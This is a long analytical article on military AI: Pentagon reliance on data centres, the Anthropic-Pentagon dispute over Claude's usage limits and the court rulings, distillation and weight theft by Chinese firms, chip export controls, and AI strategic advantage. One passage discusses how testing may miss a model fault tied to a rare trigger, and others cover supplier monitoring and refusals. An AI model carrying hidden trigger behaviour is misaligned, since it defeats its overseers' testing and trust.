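Reuters reported that the UAE was considering hardening a major AI project with underground and blast-resistant buildings. But a data centre's cooling equipment is hard to bury because it has to release heat outside. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that knocking out some of the chillers could take a site fully offline. Air defence would help, but interceptors are expensive and armed forces also want them for their bases.

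Military-owned data centres give a government more control and separate civilian services from military targets. South Korea has one for sensitive defence documents and war plans. According to Just Security, North Korea attacked it in 2017 without affecting civilian data. Military ownership therefore protected civilians but not the military's own system. Such centres are also expensive, and their chips age quickly.

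Small local models keep working when every outside link fails. They are good enough for translation, summaries and recognising vehicles, but a military that relies on them loses much of the advantage of having better frontier models, especially in cyber operations. The Pentagon's combination of its own servers, private clouds and commercial clouds is reasonable because different tasks need different protection. A unit near the front needs a model it can run without an outside connection, while analysts in the United States can use the best one available.

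For most military users, the most cost-effective protection is probably to keep a current copy of their data in a distant region and regularly practise switching to it. After the first zone failed in March, AWS began recommending that customers move out of Bahrain, and those who did so in time escaped the permanent losses. They had several weeks to act, but a Chinese attack on several sites at once might not leave that much time.

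## Company control over the models that armed forces use

A military with well-protected data centres still depends on the company that trained its AI model. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude because its developer, Anthropic, would not drop two limits on military use. American planners kept using Claude during the war because replacing it took months. The lawsuits that followed produced the best public evidence of how much control a supplier keeps over a model after delivering it.

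### What a supplier can do after delivery

An AI company can shape military use of its model through the contract and by training the model to refuse certain requests. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can also block requests, swap in a new version or close the customer's account. And it decides which cloud companies may host the model.

A company loses most of these powers once a copy of its model runs on a classified network. Anthropic supplies Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through cloud and defence companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot read the Pentagon's requests to Claude, or alter or shut down a deployed copy.

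| Means of control | On the company's own servers | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The company can look for breaches | The terms still apply, but the company can't see breaches |
| Trained refusals | Affect every customer | Stay in the delivered copy |
| Live monitoring | Can block a request | Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see |
| Updates | The company can change models when it likes | A new model has to pass government testing first |
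| Withdrawal | The company can cut off access at once | The copy keeps running, but the company can stop supplying new ones |
| Choice of host | The company picks its cloud partners | The company can refuse new hosts, but existing copies remain |

This evidence covers Anthropic's arrangements, and other suppliers' may differ. If a company refused to supply new models, the harm to US forces would be gradual, because a copy of the best American model would stay ahead of Chinese models for about seven months.

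Changes that a company makes in training, before it delivers a model, are harder to guard against. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change how a model behaves before handing it over. Testing gives only partial protection. If a model misbehaved on one request in 10,000, a test of 10,000 random requests would miss the fault about 37 per cent of the time, and a fault tied to a rare trigger would be even harder to find. But any developer's model carries this risk, and the government conceded that the risk was no greater with Claude than with its competitors.

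### How the dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

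Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Pentagon officials believed that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. Then an Anthropic executive asked a military software contractor about Claude's use in an operation overseas. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in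 AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and the court record shows no attempt to stop it. Even so, a commander who heard that a supplier had asked about one operation might wonder whether it would object to the next.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Amodei refused the terms on 26 February.

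The next afternoon Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

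### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction on 26 March that suspended both directives and one of the designations but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 8 April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

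The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She read the first law as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and not at a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without criticising it publicly, but Lin did not believe this. The Pentagon had accepted similar limits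 for two years, granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance and raised no supply chain concern until the dispute became public. Its whole risk assessment was a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorised it.

The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped some tasks for government users. He also noted that the question about the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority counted training a model to refuse as manipulating it. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble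 intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term and had tolerated the company's advocacy for years.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should carry the same sense of deceit as the words around it, such as "sabotage", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Otherwise, the government could blacklist any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction it dislikes. The same article warns that the ruling could apply to a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

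The two courts can both be right about the laws, because the laws are worded differently, but they disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Officials' statements attacking the company's "arrogance" and ideology strongly support Lin's finding of retaliation. The appeals court is right that the quarrel started over a contract term, and the Pentagon would probably have dropped Claude even without a motive to retaliate. It is harder to believe that it would have tried to cut Anthropic off from all military contractors.

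There is little evidence that trained refusals had hurt military work. Government lawyers most often cited refusals in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

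The second designation therefore remains in force for Pentagon work, though the ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

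### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Michael said in June that the move was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. On 10 September he said it was about 90 per cent complete and that he expected it to finish by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had switched months earlier, which fits the pattern that an established system can adopt a new model quickly.

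Moving nine-tenths of the work thus took about six and a half months, nearly as long as the American lead over China. Claude kept running during the move, and other American companies had models of similar quality, which kept the delay from being a disaster. A military that lost its only frontier model overnight and had no comparable replacement would be much worse off.

Michael said the change had "been great", and that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He was a party to the dispute, so his account is weak evidence. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. But the official attributed the difference to features that GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build agents, so the choice of model may explain little of it.

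The Pentagon has not published what the switch cost. The $200 million agreement is a poor guide to the cost, because much of the expense probably fell on staff who had to test new models and on contractors who had built Claude into their products. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had to re-engineer what they sell to the government.

Anthropic warned that the full set of restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It still went public in November, valued at almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The threat of losing military sales gives the Pentagon little leverage over a company with such a large commercial business.

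The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" and that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. But RedState's account of the appeals ruling lists weapons development among the permitted uses, so Michael may have been describing older restrictions that Anthropic had offered to drop.

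The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, nevertheless kept using Anthropic's Mythos. Officials evidently found it easier to replace Claude for summarising reports than to replace Mythos for finding software flaws. A supplier has the most power over the government when its model can do something that no competitor's can.

### The rule against off switches

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, requires national security agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly violate the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Breaking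 Defense reported that this provision allows a waiver for the NSA's use of Mythos.

The rule mostly forbids what suppliers already can't do to a copy of a model on a classified network. It would change more for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, where the developer can cut off access. It is unclear whether the rule covers refusals that a company trains into a model and openly discloses. Such refusals "prevent use" for some tasks, but the government would have known about them when it accepted the model. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the ban as covering changes made "without prior approval", which suggests that an agency could still agree to some limits.

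Nguyen and Horowitz argue that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides which uses are lawful. That decision could fall to the company, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress. The privacy group EPIC is harsher, writing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

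The Pentagon has also cleared more suppliers for its classified networks. Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake even apart from the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind. Having more suppliers also makes it harder for one company to impose terms, but it would help less if several companies objected to the same use, for example because their researchers threatened to resign. The replacements may also set conditions of their own. OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

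### What Chinese companies owe the state

Chinese law gives companies much less room to refuse than US law does. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the government requisition civilian property and facilities, which could plausibly include data centres, once the state orders a mobilisation. A Chinese company that objected could not expect a court to overrule the defence ministry in public, as Judge Lin did in the United States.

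These laws are broad, but their wording does not show how often the state uses them. Much of the known practice looks like ordinary buying and selling. People linked to a PLA cyber unit reportedly visited Zhipu, but even those visits do not show that anyone compelled the company to do anything.

The PLA may rarely need to compel AI companies to help it, because it can download open-weight models. DeepSeek's licence for the first version of its V3 model prohibited military use, but the company released R1 in January 2025 under a standard licence with no such ban. Anyone who has a model's weights can also retrain it to stop it refusing requests. China's 2023 rules require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", so Chinese models also have political limits. The PLA could remove those too, if its political officers allowed it.

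The United States therefore has better developers than China but weaker legal control over them. How much this weaker control narrows the American advantage depends on how often companies refuse and how good the alternatives are. So far the effect seems small. One leading company refused to allow two uses of its models, but its competitors took over most of the work, and the Pentagon kept access to frontier models throughout. The lead would be less secure if one company moved far ahead of the rest and then refused certain uses, because the government could not replace it without accepting a weaker model.

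The Pentagon could run open-weight models itself without anyone's permission, but these models are several months behind the best closed ones, and the best of them are Chinese. Using the Defense Production Act to compel a company might secure an existing model, but it would be much less useful for getting the next one, which depends on researchers who can quit.

Heavy pressure on suppliers could also leave fewer companies willing to sell to the military. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. A company that can earn most of its money elsewhere may decide a defence contract is not worth the risk.

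### Who should set the limits

The best argument for government control is democratic accountability, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says a company should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". A more practical argument is that commanders have to know before a battle what the software will do. An early analysis in Lawfare found serious legal problems with the designation but accepted that Claude raised "concerning vendor reliability issues".

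One argument for company limits is that developers know their models' weaknesses better than buyers do. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based its limits on its understanding of how its models fail, and was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. Limits can also guard against abuse where the law is out of date or officials interpret "lawful" to suit themselves. Deliberate refusals can also help the military if they stop a model from doing something its operators would regret.

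However, company limits are a weak safeguard against abuse. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude from being used for the two purposes but did not stop the Pentagon from pursuing them with another company's model. A future chief executive could also drop the limits. Only Congress or the courts could impose a rule on mass surveillance that binds every supplier, and such a rule would do little to weaken the United States in a war with China.

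Part of the disagreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons is about how reliable the models are, which is a question of fact. A test can show whether Claude reliably tells soldiers from civilians, and if it fails, a later model may pass. The Pentagon could publish the error rate it requires and let independent testers check each supplier's model against it. That would answer Anthropic's objection about reliability without giving the company a say in particular operations. However, the Pentagon would need to rebuild the testing staff it cut in 2025.

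## How long a lead lasts when models, methods and chips spread

The American lead in models is shorter than the difference in computing power would suggest. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, and Kyle Dotterrer's article for the Modern War Institute estimates that this efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would take about 2.1 years to match a given model through efficiency gains alone (3^2.1 ≈ 10). But Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, by Epoch AI's measure.

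The calculation is crude because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers and Chinese companies' compute is growing too. But part of the difference probably comes from what a follower can copy, hire or rent.

| Route | What the follower gets | How fast | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods | Weeks to months | Chips and skilled engineers |
| Open-weight models | A finished model | The day of release | The strongest closed models |
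| Distillation | Selected skills | Months, starting within a day of release | A strong base model |
| Stolen weights | A whole model | Hours, once inside | Chips to run it, and the next model |
| Researchers who move | Practical know-how | One change of job | The old employer's chips and data |
| Chips | Power to train and run models | Quick to rent, years to manufacture | Control over the supply |

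### Ideas, open models and people

Researchers posted about 12,500 AI papers to the field's main preprint server in 2021 and nearly 45,000 in 2025. DeepSeek built R1 by recombining techniques from Western research. Dotterrer contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century, but only nine countries have built a bomb, because enriched uranium is so hard to get. Chips are easier to buy than uranium, so published ideas help a follower more in AI than in nuclear weapons.

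Open-weight releases let anyone use a finished model, but the best open-weight models are now Chinese. The releases therefore do less to close China's gap with the United States than to help Chinese laboratories build on each other's work, as several did within months of R1. They also help everyone else, including countries such as Iran that could never train a frontier model themselves. Dotterrer estimates that frontier abilities reach consumer hardware within 12 months.

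Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed, and this saves the new employer compute. China depends less than it once did on researchers bringing such knowledge from abroad. The share of top AI researchers working at US institutions fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 per cent. Almost half of R1's roughly 200 authors had studied only in China.

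### What distillation copies

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and trains a weaker "student" on the answers. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this quantity:

**L = −Σ log p(yₜ | question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)**

Here yₜ is the teacher's token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the student assigns to it. L falls as the student gets better at predicting the teacher's tokens.

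A student model can learn more from each answer when it has more access to the teacher model. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes white-box distillation, which uses the teacher's internal probabilities, from black-box distillation, which uses only its text. If the teacher gives "ship" a probability of 60 per cent, "boat" 30 and "ferry" 10, a white-box student can learn all three numbers, but a black-box student gets only the word the teacher chose. A Chinese company copying a closed American model has only the text, so it needs many more examples.

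Written-out reasoning is especially valuable for training another model. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open-weight model on the output of three American models. On simple mathematics problems, the small model scored under 1 per cent before training, 3 per cent after training on questions and final answers, and 52 to 55 per cent after training on worked reasoning. On a harder set, it scored 11 per cent after training on final answers alone and only 12 to 16 per cent after training on reasoning.

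Other experiments found similar limits. *D-Skill* (2026) had a capable model compare a teacher's and a student's attempts at the same tasks and write instructions for the student. The instructions closed 75 to 95 per cent of the gap between teacher and student on spreadsheets, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles, but could not supply abilities the student lacked, such as deeper calculation. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), distillation improved performance little on some logic tasks, and using a stronger teacher did not reliably help.

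Distillation therefore works best when the student can almost do the task already. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, which gives it basic abilities and takes a great deal of compute. They then use post-training to refine how it does particular tasks. Kyle Chan told VOA that distillation mainly affects post-training (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

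Cost comparisons can hide this distinction. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced an instruction-following model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. But the Stanford team started with a Llama model, so the $600 covered only the last stage of training.

### How much Chinese companies gain

US security agencies think Chinese companies gain a great deal from distilling American models. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six companies of the practice and called it the core of their development strategy. The advisory also says that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training cost leaves out the true cost of distilled data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models,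 CISA warns* (2026).

Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, that would be about 300 billion tokens, which is a lot for post-training but little compared with the many trillions used in pretraining. Copying can also begin quickly. During an earlier campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

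Several specialists think distillation helps Chinese labs less than the agencies suggest. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives a student model's reasoning a useful start but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert judged that DeepSeek's use of Claude, as Anthropic described it in February, would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. Anthropic has since attributed over 12 million exchanges in two weeks of July to DeepSeek, so that judgement may be out of date. Moonshot says its gains with Kimi K3 came from changes to the model's architecture.

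American companies' improved defences against distillation slowed both Zhipu and Moonshot, according to people familiar with the companies cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. This slowdown is the best evidence that distillation is valuable. But both companies kept releasing models, and Moonshot switched to distilling from Google's and Meta's models.

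That switch supports the argument of Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, because a follower can distil the models of any leading company with weaker defences. Strong defences can still push a follower towards older models. According to Infobae, Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's most advanced public model, found its protection too hard to defeat and moved to the older Opus 4.6.

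### Distillation and the PLA

Chinese military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems, according to a Reuters report of 31 July 2026 that draws on more than 80 papers and patents (carried by NDTV as *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*). PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber unit, wanted a model it could run entirely on military networks. Its researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for software that monitors social media.

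Reuters also describes two uses closer to combat. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse video and support targeting after losing contact with their operators. China's Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in a simulated operation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

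These findings show wide interest in distillation, but they are weak evidence that the PLA has acquired frontier abilities from American models. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and Haiku was the smallest model in its family, so a Chinese open-weight model could have done similar work by 2025. Reuters names no American model in the drone and naval cases, where the aim was to shrink a model to fit the hardware. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes American models' step-by-step reasoning as the most valuable thing to distill, but it groups systems already in use with ones that researchers have only proposed.

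Elbaum's argument doesn't depend on these papers, since a Chinese company that copies a commercial model erodes the Pentagon's edge even if the PLA isn't involved. Elbaum proposes placing Pentagon liaisons inside AI companies so that, when they see an important new ability coming, the Pentagon can arrange to use the model before the public can. The Pentagon would also keep retraining models on fresh data from the field, which outsiders cannot easily copy.

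Early access would help the Pentagon only if it deployed the model before public release. If the Pentagon received a model three months early and took one month to deploy it, it would have two months of use before distillation could begin. The developer would lose three months of sales, so the Pentagon would probably have to pay for the delay or limit such delays to a few exceptional models.

Distillation erodes a lead in models, as Elbaum argues, but he goes too far in calling military predominance "a derivative of AI model supremacy". A distilled copy of Claude would not come with Maven's data or users, and Elbaum himself accepts that access to a frontier model is necessary but not sufficient for an operational edge.

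### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights would give the thief all of its abilities at once, including those from pretraining that distillation copies badly. A model with three trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, fills three terabytes, which an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second could carry in under seven hours. The thief would still need chips to run the model and would fall behind again when the developer released the next one.

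After the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, outsiders produced improved and compressed versions within weeks. The agencies' September advisory alleges that outputs were copied, not that weights were stolen.

Washington relies mainly on voluntary cooperation to prevent the theft of AI models. In a June memorandum, Trump told officials to work with "willing private-sector companies" on protecting models, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The chip rule of November 2026 formally abolished an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A licence requirement would not have stopped a thief, so the change matters less than security inside the companies.

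### Why compute is harder to copy

A follower can download a paper or a model, but it has to make, buy or rent chips. Export controls rely on this difference. A laboratory with 10,000 research chips could run 100 experiments at once on 100 chips each. With 1,000 chips it could run only ten, so it would take longer to learn which ideas work. Its final training run would have to be smaller or take ten times as long. It could also run only a tenth as many copies of the finished model.

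The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but in January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased the rules. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. Total exports of such a chip cannot exceed half the processing power shipped to American customers, and no chips may go to military users, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. When the White House first allowed these sales in December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 largest chip clusters mainly used chips of the H200's generation.

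Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting chips. They could not buy the best ones, but they appeared free to rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China more computing than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The rule can also reach chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already exceed the computing limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for qualifying American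 companies.

DeepSeek calculated its $5.6 million training cost using an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, which implies 2.8 million chip-hours. That run would take about five months on 750 similar chips. A company just under the limit could therefore still train a model like those of early 2025, but probably not a competitive flagship.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that BIS appears to be claiming that authority through the new rule, without the legislation. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress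 ends in early January 2027. Another bill, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on the equipment that China needs to make its own chips.

### Whether the controls work

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, a person with knowledge of the company told Reuters. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then appear around mid-2027. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November, but the rule could delay it until 2027.

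Longer intervals between releases widen the gap even if each new model is as competitive on release as the last one. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases every six months and six months old if it releases yearly, so the slower schedule adds three months to the average gap. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag of open-weight models could grow from between three and six months to about nine. Other Chinese companies would release models in between, though, and Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that some rely less on foreign data centres than Moonshot and Alibaba do.

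Critics of the controls argue that restricted chips still reach China and that the controls encourage substitutes. Reuters found 35 Chinese military patent filings that referred to Nvidia's restricted A100 chips, according to The Decoder. Zhipu responded to chip scarcity with GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three or four times as large. Chan expects the controls to widen the performance gap in the near term but make China's industry less vulnerable later. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs.

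Electricity helps China less than its total supply suggests. China is adding generating capacity 15 times as fast as the United States, according to the Modern War Institute. But 100,000 H100 chips and their servers need only about 125 megawatts. If Chinese chips used twice as much power for the same work, China would have to supply 250 megawatts, which it can easily do because that is a quarter of the output of one large nuclear reactor. Its power advantage would matter much more if it could make millions of good chips while American data centres waited for grid connections.

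The controls seem to slow Chinese developers by months rather than stop them. The reported delays are based on anonymous sources and forecasts, so the releases of 2027 will be a better test.

### Small models and large numbers of agents

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that controls on large-scale compute target the wrong danger. It uses "LLM mirage" for the belief that AI threatens security in proportion to the compute behind it. Some military uses of AI do not need a data centre full of restricted chips. Ukraine uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on boards roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. A Chinese-origin dataset called Zhousidun is meant to train software to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

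Critics of the controls are right about drones and target recognition, but their argument is weaker against the controls in general, because other military uses depend on running many copies of a powerful model at once.

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, and each agent running at the same time needs its own share of chips. Suppose agents search for a way into a network and each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table compares 1,000 attempts with 7,000 because the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022.

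| Chance per attempt | 1,000 attempts | 7,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Extra compute helps most with tasks that are hard but possible for the model, such as finding a rare flaw in well-tested software. It adds nothing when the task is easy or the model cannot do it at all. A drone needs only one copy of a model to identify a ship, but a cyber agency or a research laboratory could gain a great deal from running 7,000.

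A weaker model also needs more attempts to succeed. On Britain's simulated network The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three in ten attempts and Kimi K3 in one in ten. At those rates, Mythos Preview would need nine attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and Kimi K3 would need 29. China would therefore need about three times as many attempts, with much less compute to run them. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a defender who noticed the first few could block the rest.

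Distillation reduces the disadvantage of having fewer chips, since a smaller student model needs less compute and the same chips can run more agents. Human decisions also limit what large numbers of agents can achieve. If decisions that agents cannot speed up make up a tenth of the time a job takes, no number of agents can make the whole job more than ten times as fast. A compute advantage should therefore matter more in searching code than in planning air strikes, where people have to approve each target.

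### Which leads last longest

A lead in ideas is the shortest and often lasts only weeks or months after developers publish them. A lead in what a particular model can do lasts somewhat longer. Developers can extend it by limiting access, but rivals can start copying the model once it goes on sale. The United States has kept its lead in models for more than three years by repeatedly replacing the ones that others were copying.

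A lead in compute can last for years, because a follower has to build chip factories and learn to run them. It also helps renew the lead in models. The compute lead is politically vulnerable, because Washington can give part of it away with one decision, as it did when it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. A war that stopped production in Taiwan would slow the lead's growth.

Organisational skill is probably the hardest lead to copy, because a rival can't download the experience of a headquarters that has used AI in war or of officers who understand both the software and the fighting. A military can still lose this lead if it fails to keep skilled people. The US Army trains officers as AI specialists, but those in its AI Scholars programme have worse promotion prospects than the Army as a whole, according to the Modern War Institute, and private companies are eager to hire them.

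## Whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear deterrence

China has nuclear weapons, so even a large American advantage in targeting, drones and hacking would leave the United States exposed to devastating retaliation. Some writers argue that AI could remove this vulnerability by giving one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals and their nuclear deterrents. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines this advantage as the ability to put all other states' nuclear arsenals out of action at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. By this definition, disarming China alone would not be enough, because Russia could still retaliate.

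### How months could turn into decades

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that once AI systems can do AI research, a laboratory could run huge numbers of them day and night. Their discoveries would make the next systems better researchers, until AI far exceeded human ability. The leading country would then set billions of automated scientists and engineers to work on weapons. Aschenbrenner expects them to make a century of military progress in less than ten years, while robot factories build what they design.

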